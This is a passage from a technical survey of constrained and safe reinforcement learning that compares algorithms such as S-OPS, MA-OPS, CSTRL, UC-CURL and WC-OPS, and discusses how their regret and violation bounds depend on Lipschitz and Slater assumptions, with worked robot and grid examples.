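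The algorithm scores each action by adding an optimistic estimate of future reward to λ times a pessimistic estimate of future safety. The policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm uses bisection to search for a small λ at which the policy passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest λ fails, the agent runs the known safe policy. This happens in at most D³H⁴/δ₀² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

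The regret is of order H⁴√(D⁵K)/δ₀, plus a term that barely grows with K. Neither bound depends on the number of states. However, the method handles only one constraint, and the analysis assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs. A table of states and actions is a special case with D = SA, which is 64 for the grid. The factor √(D⁵) is then 32,768, whereas the corresponding factor for DOPE is S√A = 32. The method is therefore useful only when a few features describe many states.

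### Rewards that change and a known policy with a small margin

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies a setting where an adversary chooses new rewards for every episode, while the costs vary randomly around fixed averages. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best fixed safe policy in hindsight.

They build on S-OPS, an earlier algorithm that mixes policies instead of restricting the planner to safe ones. S-OPS chooses a candidate policy using optimistic costs and then computes an upper bound w on its true cost. If w exceeds τ, the agent tosses a coin before the episode and follows the known safe policy with probability

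ψ = (w − τ) / (w − c⁰).

The agent follows the safe policy, whose expected cost is c⁰, with probability ψ. Otherwise it follows the candidate, whose expected cost is at most w. Choosing ψ so that ψc⁰ + (1 − ψ)w = τ keeps the overall expected cost within the limit τ. For example, if the limit is 1/4, the safe policy has zero cost and the candidate costs at most 0.4, then ψ is 0.375. The agent can therefore collect data about new policies from the first episode.

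The guarantee applies to the mixture's expected cost, averaged over the coin toss. If the coin selects the candidate, the agent follows it for the whole episode, even though the candidate's own expected cost may be above the limit. A designer who objects to the robot that tosses one coin for 100 steps should object to this as well. OptPess-LP and DOPE do not run such candidates, because the policy they select has to pass the cost test without being mixed with the safe policy.

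S-OPS has regret of order √K/δ₀ in the number of episodes, K, and the known policy's margin, δ₀. This bound is poor if the known policy barely meets the limit, even if much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by searching for a safe policy with a larger margin. It finds the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable estimates (the optimistic value), then computes that policy's margin under the least favourable ones (the pessimistic value). The optimistic value is an upper bound on δ, the largest margin that any policy attains. The search ends when either the pessimistic value or the known policy's margin is at least half the optimistic value. Until then, the agent mixes its candidates with the known policy to stay within the limit.

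The total regret is of order

√K/δ + 1/(δ₀δ).

For δ₀ = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and a million episodes, this formula gives 2,200, while √K/δ₀ gives 100,000. Zuo and Stradi prove that the dependence on K and the two margins is optimal up to logarithms. Part of their proof is a version of the two-button argument in which the learner also has a known safe action.

### A curved objective with linear limits

The regret results so far concern additive rewards. CSTRL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, combines every-policy safety with a nonlinear objective. It handles several rewards at once, such as efficiency, energy use and fairness, and minimises

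μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ (Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ) / μ).

Here Vᵢ is the policy's expected total of reward i, and Vᵢ* is the highest total of that reward that any safe policy achieves. The user chooses the weights λᵢ, while μ and ι are positive constants. For small μ, the formula is close to the largest weighted shortfall, where the shortfall for reward i is Vᵢ* − Vᵢ. For example, if two rewards each have weight 0.5 and fall short by 10 and 2, the larger weighted shortfall is 5, and the formula gives 5.02 with μ = 1 and a negligible ι. The formula is convex in the expected totals, so minimising it is the same as maximising a concave f.

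Li and colleagues prove that minimising this function for all positive weights yields exactly the safe Pareto optimal policies. A safe policy is Pareto optimal if no other safe policy improves one reward without reducing another.

The targets Vᵢ* are unknown, so in each round the learner runs one policy for the main objective and another for each reward, to learn how high that reward can go. It updates each policy's occupancy measure in the direction of higher optimistic reward and moves the result to the nearest measure that meets the limits under optimistic costs. It then mixes the resulting policy with the known safe policy by the same rule as S-OPS. With high probability, every mixture it runs and the final policy satisfy every limit in expectation.

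After T rounds, the final policy's loss is at most of order

H⁵ S^1.5 √A / (δ₀² √T)

for limits on total cost, apart from smaller terms. Halving the margin quadruples this bound, whereas it only doubles the leading terms for OptPess-LP and DOPE. The bound is also very loose. For the grid with a margin of 3, it falls below 30, the most that the objective can vary, only after about 130 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. It covers only the final policy and says nothing directly about the utility lost during training.

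CSTRL derives its final policy from the average occupancy measure of all the main policies it has run. The algorithm defines this average using the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. A mixture of the same policies has the same expected totals and doesn't require knowing those probabilities.

In another version, the agent explores before anyone has chosen the weights. It runs safe policies that seek out states and actions with uncertain estimates, and can then plan for any weights without further interaction. This version has the same safety guarantee, and its error also shrinks like 1/√T if the planner runs for long enough.

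### What CSTRL must know in advance

The standard version of CSTRL requires a strictly safe policy and its exact expected cost under every limit. Li and colleagues also analyse what happens if the learner knows less. The table gives their bounds for the grid with one limit and a margin of 3, for both the known policy and the safest one.

| What the learner knows | Initial phase | Length of that phase | Violation |
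|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its costs | None | 0 | Zero |
| A strictly safe policy | Runs it to measure its costs | About 14,600 episodes | Zero |
| Only that a strictly safe policy exists | Searches for one | On the order of 92 million episodes | Bounded total |

The second row assumes a million episodes and 95% confidence, and includes all constants. Measuring the costs of a single policy is relatively quick because the learner has to estimate only one average for each limit. The time required is proportional to H²/δ₀² and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

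The third row ignores constants and logarithms. Here the learner sets up a game between two algorithms. One puts weights on the limits, with more weight on those that are closest to failing or already broken, and the other looks for policies with a low weighted cost. The search ends when the total margin by which the observed costs fall below the limit is large enough for every limit. With high probability, the mixture of all the policies tried is then strictly safe, and CSTRL uses it as its known safe policy.

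Policies may break the limits during this search. Li and colleagues bound the total cancellation-free violation by H times the length of the search. They call the bound constant because it doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but for the grid it is about 2.8 billion. An agent that runs for a million episodes might never finish the search, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about that agent.

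Liu and colleagues had already obtained a constant bound with a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which is a primal-dual method with tightening. It requires a cost that some strictly safe policy achieves, but not the policy itself. Its bound applies only to the signed sum of violations, so the bound for CSTRL is stronger in this respect.

### Extending the method to curved constraints

All these guarantees that every policy run is safe are for linear constraints. A limited search found no published theorem that guarantees this for general convex constraints and a concave objective. The result of Agarwal and colleagues covers both, but only for the average cost over a run.

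When there are only a few costs, several linear limits can approximate a curved one. Suppose a pair of costs must stay within a given distance of a reference point, so the allowed region is a disc. A regular polygon with 16 sides fits inside the disc and reaches at least 98% of the radius in every direction. Each side is a limit on a weighted sum of the two costs, which can be shifted and rescaled into the form CSTRL requires. CSTRL's bound depends only logarithmically on the number of limits, so 16 limits are hardly worse than one if the margin is the same. But the number of limits needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of costs.

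A more direct method uses the Lipschitz constant. Let Ĉ be a policy's estimated costs and U the summed uncertainty about them, so that the errors |C − Ĉ| add up to at most U. Then g(C) is at most g(Ĉ) + L × U, so every policy that satisfies

g(Ĉ) + L × U ≤ 0

is safe. In the estimated model, Ĉ and U are both linear in the occupancy measure. The left side is therefore convex, and planning remains a convex program.

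In the two-speed robot example, the constraint is x² ≤ 1/4, L = 2, and we assume going slow is known to have zero cost. If the estimated cost of going fast is 1, with an uncertainty of 0.1, the condition becomes x² + 0.2x ≤ 1/4 and allows x up to 0.41. With an uncertainty of 0.01, it allows x up to 0.49. Even with no data, when the cost of going fast is known only to lie between 0 and 1, the robot can go fast 24% of the time.

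Adding the uncertainty to the cost, as OptPess-LP does, wouldn't always be safe. The robot from before has to go fast between 40% and 60% of the time to keep pace with a conveyor belt. With an uncertainty of 0.2, a policy that goes fast 35% of the time (x = 0.35) has a pessimistic cost of 0.42, so it would pass the test even though it is too slow. The Lipschitz condition accepts only x = 1/2 at first, and values from about 0.44 to 0.55 once the uncertainty has fallen to 0.1.

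The regret argument also seems to carry over. Suppose the known safe policy has g ≤ −δ₀. The agent runs it until g(Ĉ) + L × U is at most −δ₀/2 for that policy, which happens by the time its uncertainty has fallen to δ₀/(4L). The wait is therefore proportional to (L/δ₀)². After that, by convexity, some mixture of the benchmark and the safe policy passes the test. If F is the range of f, an exploration bonus of

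(L + 4LF/δ₀) × U

makes up for the utility that the mixture gives up, provided that U also includes the uncertainty about the reward and L applies to f as well. For L = 1 and F = H, this has the same factor, 1 + 4H/δ₀, as the bonus in OptPess-LP. The planner maximises f plus the bonus, which is still concave, and the regret should again grow like √K.

Mixing also works for nonlinear convex constraints. If a candidate policy has g at most w > 0, then following the safe policy with probability w/(w + δ₀) and the candidate otherwise keeps g of the expected costs at or below zero.

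This is only a sketch, and a full proof would need uncertainty bounds that hold for all policies at once. ConRL's bonus is too small for this because it covers only errors about the benchmark, while a safety test has to cover whichever policy the planner selects after seeing the data. The larger penalties of OptPess-LP or DOPE would be sufficient. The learner would also need an upper bound on L before the first episode. If the value it uses is smaller than L, the test may accept unsafe policies. Using a value twice as large as necessary quadruples the bound on the initial wait.

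## How much depends on the Lipschitz assumption?

A safety test for curved constraints needs an upper bound on L to convert uncertainty about costs into uncertainty about g. The proofs for ConRL and UC-CURL also use L to bound the errors in f and g that result from errors in estimated rewards and costs. ConRL's bounds for curved functions therefore contain L, and UC-CURL's margin has to grow with L.

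The Lipschitz assumption mainly affects how fast a learner improves. If f is merely continuous, the error in f still goes to zero as the estimates improve, but it can shrink much more slowly. For example, an error of 0.0001 in x can change √x by 0.01 when x is near zero. Reducing the error in √x tenfold can then require estimates 100 times as accurate, which need 10,000 times as much data. The same reduction for a Lipschitz function needs about 100 times as much data.

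A safety test could even work without L. The planner knows g, so it can compute the worst value of g over all costs consistent with the data. Since g is convex, this value occurs at a corner of the box of possible costs, and three costs give only eight corners to check. For the two-speed robot, if the estimated cost of going fast is 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, the expected cost of policy x is at most 1.1x. Every x up to 0.45 passes this test, compared with 0.41 for the Lipschitz test.

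### Lipschitz and smooth functions

Many algorithms also need f to be smooth, meaning that for some constant β, its slope never changes by more than β times the change in its input. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, that the function and its tangent at any point differ by at most β/2 times the squared distance from that point.

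The robot's objective, 2x − x², has L = 2 and β = 2. The conveyor-belt constraint, |x − 1/2| − 0.1, has L = 1 but isn't smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 1/2. The largest excess over several ceilings also has corners, so it isn't smooth either.

ConRL and UC-CURL pass f and g to a convex solver, so corners don't affect their regret bounds. They do affect methods that follow the slope of f, such as the one Hazan and colleagues use to spread an agent's visits evenly. In each round it adds a policy to its mixture with weight η, using the slope of f at the old mixture as a reward. The slope is exact only there, so each step can lose up to η²β. To come within ε of the best value, η must be of order ε/β, and the method needs about

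10 × (β/ε) × log(10B/ε)

rounds, where B is a bound on the slope. The number of rounds is therefore proportional to β but grows only logarithmically with B.

Following gradients is attractive in large environments, where the full convex program would be too big to solve. For example, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses f only through its local gradients.

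In a single run without resets, corners in f also worsen the regret bound. Cheung's algorithm changes policy when the slope of f has changed enough, and after each change the agent may spend time travelling between states. If f is smooth, the number of changes after T steps is at most of order √T, and regret is at most of order 1/√T. If f is only Lipschitz, these bounds become T^(2/3) and 1/T^(1/3). After a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret bound is 0.001 if f is smooth and 0.01 if it is only Lipschitz.

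Replacing a function that has corners with a smooth one doesn't always help. Suppose the agent should bring its average outcomes into an attainable target set. The squared distance to the set is smooth, unlike the plain distance, and both are zero for the same policies. But a squared distance of order 1/√T corresponds to a distance of order 1/T^(1/4), or about 0.03 after a million steps. Minimising the plain distance gives a better bound of 0.01, even though its rate is slower than 1/√T.

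### Objectives with infinite slopes

Agarwal and colleagues list fairness, entropy and divergence from an expert as uses for their method. They assume that f and g are Lipschitz, and remark that adding regularisation often achieves this in practice. For entropy and most divergences, their theorem therefore applies to the regularised objective.

If the agent spends a share d of its time on a state-action pair, that pair contributes −d log d to the entropy. The slope of this term is −log d − 1, which is 5.9 at d = 0.001, 12.8 at d = 0.000001 and infinite at d = 0. Early in training, d is often zero because the agent hasn't tried every action yet, so a method that uses the slope as a reward would give untried actions an infinite reward.

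However, the slope grows so slowly that entropy is almost Lipschitz. Wolf and colleagues prove that an error of u in the occupancy measure changes the entropy by at most an amount of order u log(SA/u), where SA is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, an error of 0.001 changes it by at most about 0.012. A learner that plans with the whole function, as UC-CURL does, should therefore lose only a logarithmic factor if it uses the true entropy, although UC-CURL's theorem doesn't cover this case.

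Divergence from an expert can be a more serious problem, depending on its direction. Let q be the expert's share of time on a pair. The sum of d log(d/q) behaves like entropy when d is near zero, but it is infinite if the agent does something the expert never does. The sum of q log(q/d) is infinite if the agent never does something the expert does, and its slope near d = 0 grows like q/d, much faster than a logarithm. Hazan and colleagues suggest that this second form, with q equal across pairs, may push an agent towards even coverage more strongly than entropy does, and they use it in their experiments.

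Logarithmic fairness has the same steep slope. If a user's service is 0.002, an error of 0.001 can change its logarithm by 0.7. But the best policy usually keeps each user's service well above zero. When f is the sum of the logarithms of n users' service, the best policy gives each user at least 1/n of what that user could get if the provider served nobody else. This follows because no small change to the best policy can increase f. If there are ten users and each could get one unit alone, the designer can replace log x below x = 0.1 with its tangent line at 0.1. The new function is concave, its slope never exceeds 10, and the best policy remains optimal.

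Another option is to choose a Lipschitz measure of fairness from the start. Cheung considers the total service of the κ worst-served users. This function is concave and Lipschitz but has corners, so his slower rate applies.

### Smoothing the entropy

The standard repair for entropy, which Hazan and colleagues introduced, replaces log d with log(d + σ) for a small positive σ. The objective becomes

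−Σ d log(d + σ).

The smoothed entropy has a maximum slope of about log(1/σ) and a curvature of at most 2/σ, and it is below the true entropy by at most SAσ. Wolf and colleagues set σ = ε/(4SA), so the smoothing error is at most a quarter of the permitted error ε. The table shows the result for 100 state-action pairs.

| Accuracy ε | σ | Steepest slope | Bound on curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 8.3 | 8,000 |
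| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 10.6 | 80,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000025 | 12.9 | 800,000 |

The repair therefore adds little training for methods that only need a Lipschitz function, but much more for those that need a smooth one. At an accuracy of 0.1, the formula of Hazan and colleagues gives about 5.4 million rounds for the smoothed entropy, compared with about 1,060 for an objective with β = 2 and slopes of at most 2.

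The effect on the amount of data is even larger. An error in the estimated distribution of visits changes the slope by up to β times as much, so the estimate must be β times as accurate. This takes β² times as many episodes in each round, and the number of rounds is also proportional to β. The total number of episodes therefore contains a term of order β³/ε³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is about 500 trillion for the smoothed entropy and 8,000 for β = 2.

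These worst-case figures are probably far too pessimistic. The curvature is extreme only in states where the agent spends almost no time. In a state where it spends 1% of its time, the curvature is about 100. In preliminary experiments by Hazan and colleagues, the agent learned to reach the accessible states within a small number of rounds.

Smoothing still weakens later bounds. Wolf and colleagues' gradient-based penalty method needs on the order of (SA + 1)³/ε⁶ simulated runs, and (SA + 1)³ is about a million for 100 state-action pairs. The power of ε would be the same without smoothing, because the penalty already has a curvature of order 1/ε. In a single long run, the regret of Cheung's method for the true entropy falls like 1/T^(1/3), the same rate as for a function with corners.

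Smoothing a constraint also changes which policies it allows. If a limit applies to the sum of d log(d/q), replacing log d with log(d + σ) raises the sum by up to SAσ. Every policy that meets the smoothed limit then also meets the true one, so this change tightens the constraint slightly. Adding σ to q loosens the constraint, because the penalty becomes finite for actions that the expert never takes, and the agent may then take them.

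### Why the scale of g doesn't matter

L alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Multiplying g by 10 leaves the allowed policies unchanged but multiplies both L and the Slater constant δ by 10. For the robot's constraint, L is 2 and δ is 1/4. After rescaling they are 20 and 2.5, and their ratio is still 8. Only this ratio can affect the utility a learner loses because of the constraint. The violation is measured in the units of g, so it also becomes 10 times as large.

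This gives a quick way to check published bounds. A comparison table by Agarwal and colleagues lists a violation bound for ConRL without the factor L. This bound can't hold for every curved g, because rescaling g would change the violation but not the bound.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that δ is larger than

L · M · S · T_M · √A,

where M is the number of costs and T_M is the longest expected time between two states. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, g can't vary by more than L · M. If some policy has g ≤ −δ for such a large δ, then no policy can break the limit, and the constraint is pointless.

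They relax this condition for runs that will last at least T steps by multiplying the right side by √(log T / T). With 10 states, 4 actions, one cost and T_M = 10, a constraint that excludes at least one policy can meet the relaxed condition only if T is at least about 530,000. If L/δ is 8, as for the robot, T must be at least about 45 million.

The value of L also depends on whether f applies to totals or averages. ConRL uses the total reward over an episode, and UC-CURL uses the average per step. In a 30-step episode, the robot's objective as a function of its total X is 2(X/30) − (X/30)², so L is 2/30 instead of 2. Errors in the total are 30 times as large as errors in the average, which cancels the effect of the smaller L. But comparing two bounds that contain L would be misleading without first converting L to the same units.

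### Recent work on functions with corners

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the theory of the general constrained case as largely unexplored. A recent advance from optimisation, *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and colleagues, 2025), studies problems that are not convex in their original variables but become convex after a change of variables, as happens when one describes a policy by its occupancy measure. Its algorithms work in the original variables and don't require the transformation to be known.

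For functions with corners, the method solves a series of easier problems. Each one adds a quadratic penalty for moving away from the current point and slightly shifts the constraint. To get within ε of both the best value and the constraint limit, the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ slope and function evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. For smooth functions, another algorithm in the same paper needs only about 1/ε if the best value is known. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first needs a million evaluations and the second needs 100. Neither result requires a strictly safe point.

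Both results still assume bounded slopes, so they cover functions with corners but not entropy, whose slope can be infinite. They also assume exact slopes and values, which a reinforcement learner has to estimate, and they don't guarantee that the intermediate policies are safe. Wolf and colleagues, all of whom also worked on this paper, leave extending their reinforcement learning method to constraints with corners for future work.

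Another approach is to measure curvature relative to a reference function instead of squared distance. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves a condition of this kind, called relative smoothness, for an objective that combines several rewards. Relative smoothness would suit entropy, because entropy has constant curvature relative to negative entropy. But the paper's proof assumes ordinary smoothness, so it doesn't cover the true entropy.

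### Limits that the theory excludes

All these functions are at least continuous wherever they are finite. Suppose instead that an operator pays a fixed fine for every policy that exceeds a limit, however slightly. The fine jumps at the limit, so it is neither Lipschitz nor convex. A shrinking violation is reassuring only if a small excess does little harm, and here any excess incurs the full fine. ConRL's policies for the robot exceed the limit by less and less, but they exceed it every time, so the total fine grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

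Other limits aren't functions of expected behaviour. A designer might require that at most 1% of episodes exceed a cost limit. As the coin-tossing robot showed, policies with the same expected cost can exceed the limit in half their episodes or in none, so no function g of that cost can express this requirement. Wolf and colleagues cite work in robotics that maximises entropy under a limit on such a probability, but describe it as heuristic, with no convergence guarantees.

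The theory can sometimes cover such a limit if the state includes the cost so far. The probability of exceeding the limit is then the probability of ending in certain states, which is linear in the occupancy measure. But this increases the number of states. In the grid with 16 cells and 30 steps, a cost of 0 or 1 per step has 31 possible totals, so the number of states grows from 16 to 496. Ignoring logarithms, ConRL's bound then becomes informative after about 27 billion episodes instead of 28 million.

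A rule that the agent must never enter a certain state can be written as "the expected share of time in this state is at most zero". This constraint is linear and has L = 1, even though the rule seems to involve a jump from acceptable to unacceptable at the first visit. But a share of time can't be negative, so no policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

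## How much depends on the Slater condition?

A rule that forbids a state outright always fails the Slater condition, because no policy can satisfy it with a margin. How much that matters depends on the algorithm, because proofs in this field use a strictly safe policy for three purposes. Such a policy bounds the multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of violation in methods that penalise violations. It also limits the utility lost by tightening the constraints, since a mixture of the best policy and a strictly safe one meets the stricter limit. Finally, it gives a learner that must never run an unsafe policy something to run in the first episode.

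Only safe exploration requires the learner to know the policy. For the other two purposes, the policy only has to exist, though some algorithms also need to know the size of its margin.

| Purpose | What the learner has to know | Effect of halving the margin δ |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding the multiplier | Usually δ, or a lower bound on it | The bound doubles |
| Limiting the cost of tightening | δ, or nothing if the tightening shrinks over time | The bound on lost utility doubles |
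| Exploring safely from the start | The policy itself | The bound on the initial wait quadruples |

### The price of a violation

A primal-dual method replaces the constrained problem with maximising f − νg, where ν ≥ 0 is the multiplier. Let f* be the best value of f within the limit g ≤ 0. For any ν, the new maximum is at least f*, because the best allowed policy has g ≤ 0 and so subtracting νg does not lower its value. Strong duality, in the form these methods need, means that for some finite multiplier ν* the maximum is exactly f*, so no policy can raise f − ν*g above f* by breaking the limit.

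Now take a strictly safe policy with value f° and g ≤ −δ. Its penalty is negative, so it receives a bonus of at least ν* × δ. Its total still can't exceed f*, which gives

f° + ν* × δ ≤ f*, and therefore ν* ≤ (f* − f°) / δ.

The multiplier ν* is at most the utility lost by using the strictly safe policy, divided by that policy's margin δ. If each of the H steps in an episode earns a reward between 0 and 1, this bound is at most H/δ. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses the bound in that form for linear constraints. The derivation also works for a concave f and a convex g, because the Slater condition guarantees that ν* exists in that case.

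For the two-speed robot with the limit x² ≤ 1/4, f* is 3/4. Always going slow has value 0 and margin 1/4, so the bound on the multiplier is 3. The true multiplier is 1, since 2x − x² − ν(x² − 1/4) is highest at x = 1/(1 + ν), which is 1/2 when ν = 1. Going fast a quarter of the time gives a tighter bound of about 1.7, because it loses much less utility even though its margin is smaller, at 3/16.

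Designers need such a bound because a primal-dual method usually caps its multiplier at some value U. If the cap is too low, the method settles on a policy that breaks the limit. With U = 0.5, the robot would go fast two-thirds of the time. A cap only slightly above ν* is also a problem. Many proofs first bound the lost utility and the penalty together, by showing that

f* − f + U × [g]₊ ≤ e

for some error e. A policy can beat f* by at most ν* × [g]₊, so the violation [g]₊ is at most e/(U − ν*). For the robot, this is e/2 with a cap of 3 but 10e with a cap of 1.1. A very high cap has its own cost, because the price can then swing further and e grows. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of δ, but no example of a safe policy.

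### Why curved constraints need a margin more

Suppose the robot must never go fast, and the designer writes this rule as x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies the rule, and the objective there is 0. With multiplier ν, the penalised objective is 2x − (1 + ν)x². Its maximum is 1/(1 + ν), which is above 0 for every finite ν. The maximum occurs at x = 1/(1 + ν), so even at ν = 99 the robot goes fast on 1% of its steps.

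The linear constraint x ≤ 0 allows the same policy. With ν = 2, the penalised objective is −x², which is highest at x = 0, so a multiplier of 2 is enough.

The two constraints differ in how steeply they rise at the edge of the allowed region. Going fast on 1% of steps raises f by 0.0199 but violates x² ≤ 0 by only 0.0001, a ratio of 199 units of utility per unit of violation. At 0.1% of steps, the ratio is 1,999. Under x ≤ 0, it never exceeds 2. The Slater condition rules out constraints that are flat at the edge, as x² is, because a convex function that equals −δ somewhere and reaches zero at the edge must have a slope there of at least δ divided by the distance between the two points.

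With linear constraints, a finite multiplier exists even without the Slater condition, as long as there are finitely many states and actions, f is Lipschitz and at least one policy meets the constraints. The allowed region has flat sides, so a policy's distance from it is at most proportional to the violation. Since f is Lipschitz, the utility a policy can gain by violating the constraints is also at most proportional to the violation.

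But the multiplier can be very large. If going fast has a cost of only 0.001 per step, the constraint becomes 0.001x ≤ 0 and the multiplier has to be 2,000. A learner that hasn't yet estimated the cost can't determine how large the multiplier must be. For linear constraints, the existence of a sufficient multiplier doesn't depend on the Slater condition, but the condition bounds how large it must be.

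A steep objective can cause the same problem as a flat constraint. Suppose the robot maximises the entropy of its choice of speed subject to x ≤ 0. The maximum of the penalised objective is log(1 + e^(−ν)), which exceeds the constrained maximum of 0 for every finite ν. The gap is negligible in practice, since it is below 0.00005 at ν = 10. The squared constraint would need a multiplier of about 20,000 to get that close. A designer who wants to forbid something entirely should therefore limit its share of time directly rather than the square of that share.

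### How large a margin UC-CURL assumes

UC-CURL has no multiplier to bound and starts without a known safe policy. Its proof uses the Slater condition only to limit the loss from tightening the constraints, but it assumes much more than a positive margin. Its basic condition, δ > L · M · S · T_M · √A, can't hold for any constraint that some policy violates, as the discussion of scale showed.

The early steps of the run determine how large a margin the condition requires. UC-CURL tightens the limit by K√(ln t / t) at step t, where K is proportional to the product on the right side of the condition. The mixing argument works only while this tightening is at most the margin δ. Since √(ln t / t) peaks at about 0.61 near the third step, a margin larger than K is enough to keep the tightened problem solvable at every step.

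If the designer knows that the run will last at least T steps, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can start with the smaller tightening K√(ln T / T) and hold it constant until step T. The relaxed condition therefore multiplies the right side by √(log T / T).

With 10 states, 4 actions, T_M = 20 and L · M/δ = 10, T divided by log T must exceed (10 × 10 × 20 × 2)², or 16 million. T must therefore be at least about 310 million steps, which would take almost ten years at one step per second.

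Even then, the guarantee on utility would be empty, because at that length the tightening equals δ and the mixing argument puts all the weight on the strictly safe policy and none on the best policy. Keeping the safe policy's weight at 10% or less would require a run of about 39 billion steps, assuming K is exactly the product in the condition.

Wolf and colleagues call this a strong form of the Slater condition and point out that Bai and colleagues need only the classical one. But Triple-Q, like UC-CURL, has demanding initial requirements. According to Agarwal and colleagues, its analysis assumes at least on the order of (SAH/δ)⁵ episodes, which is about 100 trillion for the grid with 16 cells, 4 moves, 30 steps and a margin of 3.

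A modified algorithm could probably work under a weaker condition. While the tightening exceeds δ, the agent could follow whichever policy has the lowest estimated g, then start optimising f once the tightened problem has a solution. Violations in this phase would add up to a fixed amount, which the paper's definition of "zero violation" permits. In the example above, however, that amount could be very large.

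### How much data zero violation requires

The cost of a small margin is easier to see in the number of episodes a learner needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two targets for a problem with one additive cost. In the relaxed version, the returned policy must come within η of the best reward and may exceed the limit by up to η. In the strict version, it must come within η of the best reward without exceeding the limit at all. Up to logarithms, the numbers of episodes that suffice are of order

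S · A · H³ / η² for the relaxed target, and

S · A · H⁵ / (η² δ²) for the strict target,

where δ is the largest margin that any policy attains. The table gives these values for the grid with η = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Largest margin 3 | Largest margin 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of at most 1 | 1.7 million episodes | 1.7 million episodes |
| No violation | 170 million episodes | 17 billion episodes |

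The extra factor of (H/δ)² comes from tightening the limit. By the mixing argument, planning against a limit that is stricter by Δ reduces the reward by at most HΔ/δ. To keep this loss below η/2, the learner can tighten the limit by only ηδ/(2H), which is 0.05 for the grid with a margin of 3. Its errors in estimating the cost have to fit within that 0.05, while the relaxed version allows errors of about 0.5. The estimates therefore have to be about ten times as accurate, which takes about 100 times as much data.

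Neither rate can be improved much. The relaxed one matches a known lower bound for problems with no constraint at all, so adding a constraint that the learner may violate slightly requires almost no extra data. The strict one matches a lower bound for learners with a generative model. That bound also applies to agents that learn from ordinary episodes, because a generative model could simulate those episodes. The original bound is for discounted problems, and Liu, Li and Yang translate it by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. The bound implies that the data needed to guarantee zero violation grows without limit as the margin shrinks toward zero.

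The relaxed result doesn't depend on δ because the algorithm raises the limit by τ = η/2 before planning. Every policy that meets the true limit meets the raised one with a margin of at least τ, so the multiplier is at most H/τ = 2H/η in any environment. Raising the limit also works for curved constraints, but the policy can then exceed the original limit. If the robot's rule x² ≤ 0 becomes x² ≤ 0.01, a multiplier of 9 is enough, and the robot goes fast 10% of the time.

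For the strict target, the algorithm takes δ as an input but doesn't need a safe policy. Before each episode, it plans by adjusting the multiplier many times and averaging the policies it finds. With a fixed multiplier, the planner can work backwards from the last step, as MOMA does. Rounding the multiplier to a grid of values keeps the number of cases in the proof manageable. With the theorem's grid settings, and ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about 810,000 rounds of planning per episode for the relaxed target and 9 million for the strict one.

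The strict guarantee covers the policy the algorithm returns, a mixture of all the policies it has run. During training, the guarantee applies only to the signed sum of violations, so individual policies may exceed the limit. The results cover only linear constraints.

### Linear constraints without a margin

A learner that plans within a set of apparently safe policies uses no Lagrange multiplier, so it does not need the Slater condition to bound one. The √K bounds for Efroni and colleagues' optimistic linear program therefore hold without the condition, whereas the bounds for one of their primal-dual methods assume it and grow like 1/δ.

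*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) extends the set-based approach to rewards that an adversary picks each episode. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, subtracts a bonus from the estimated costs and keeps every occupancy measure that could still be safe. In each episode it takes a small step towards higher reward within this set. If the costs vary randomly around fixed averages, the set contains all the truly safe measures with high probability, so it isn't empty even if the only safe policy meets the constraints with no margin.

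The regret and cancellation-free violation of WC-OPS again grow like √K. For an earlier algorithm that handles the same range of problems, regret and signed violation are both of order √K/ρ² or K^(3/4), whichever is smaller, where ρ is a kind of Slater constant. With ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, ignoring other factors, this gives about 32,000 for the earlier algorithm and 1,000 for WC-OPS.

In synthetic tests with random rewards and costs, WC-OPS had regret close to that of Efroni and colleagues' linear program and clearly lower constraint violation. Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual method had higher regret than either. These results agree with the theory, but a few synthetic problems can't show how often the Slater condition fails in practice or how much worse primal-dual methods perform when it does.

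A margin matters again if an adversary can also change the constraints between episodes. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that no learner can then guarantee that both average regret and average violation go to zero. WC-OPS still keeps the signed violation at order √K without a Slater condition, but it guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward attainable without constraints, where ρ is a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every state-action pair it can visit, in every episode. The fraction is 20% for ρ = 0.25, and for ρ = 0 there is no reward guarantee.

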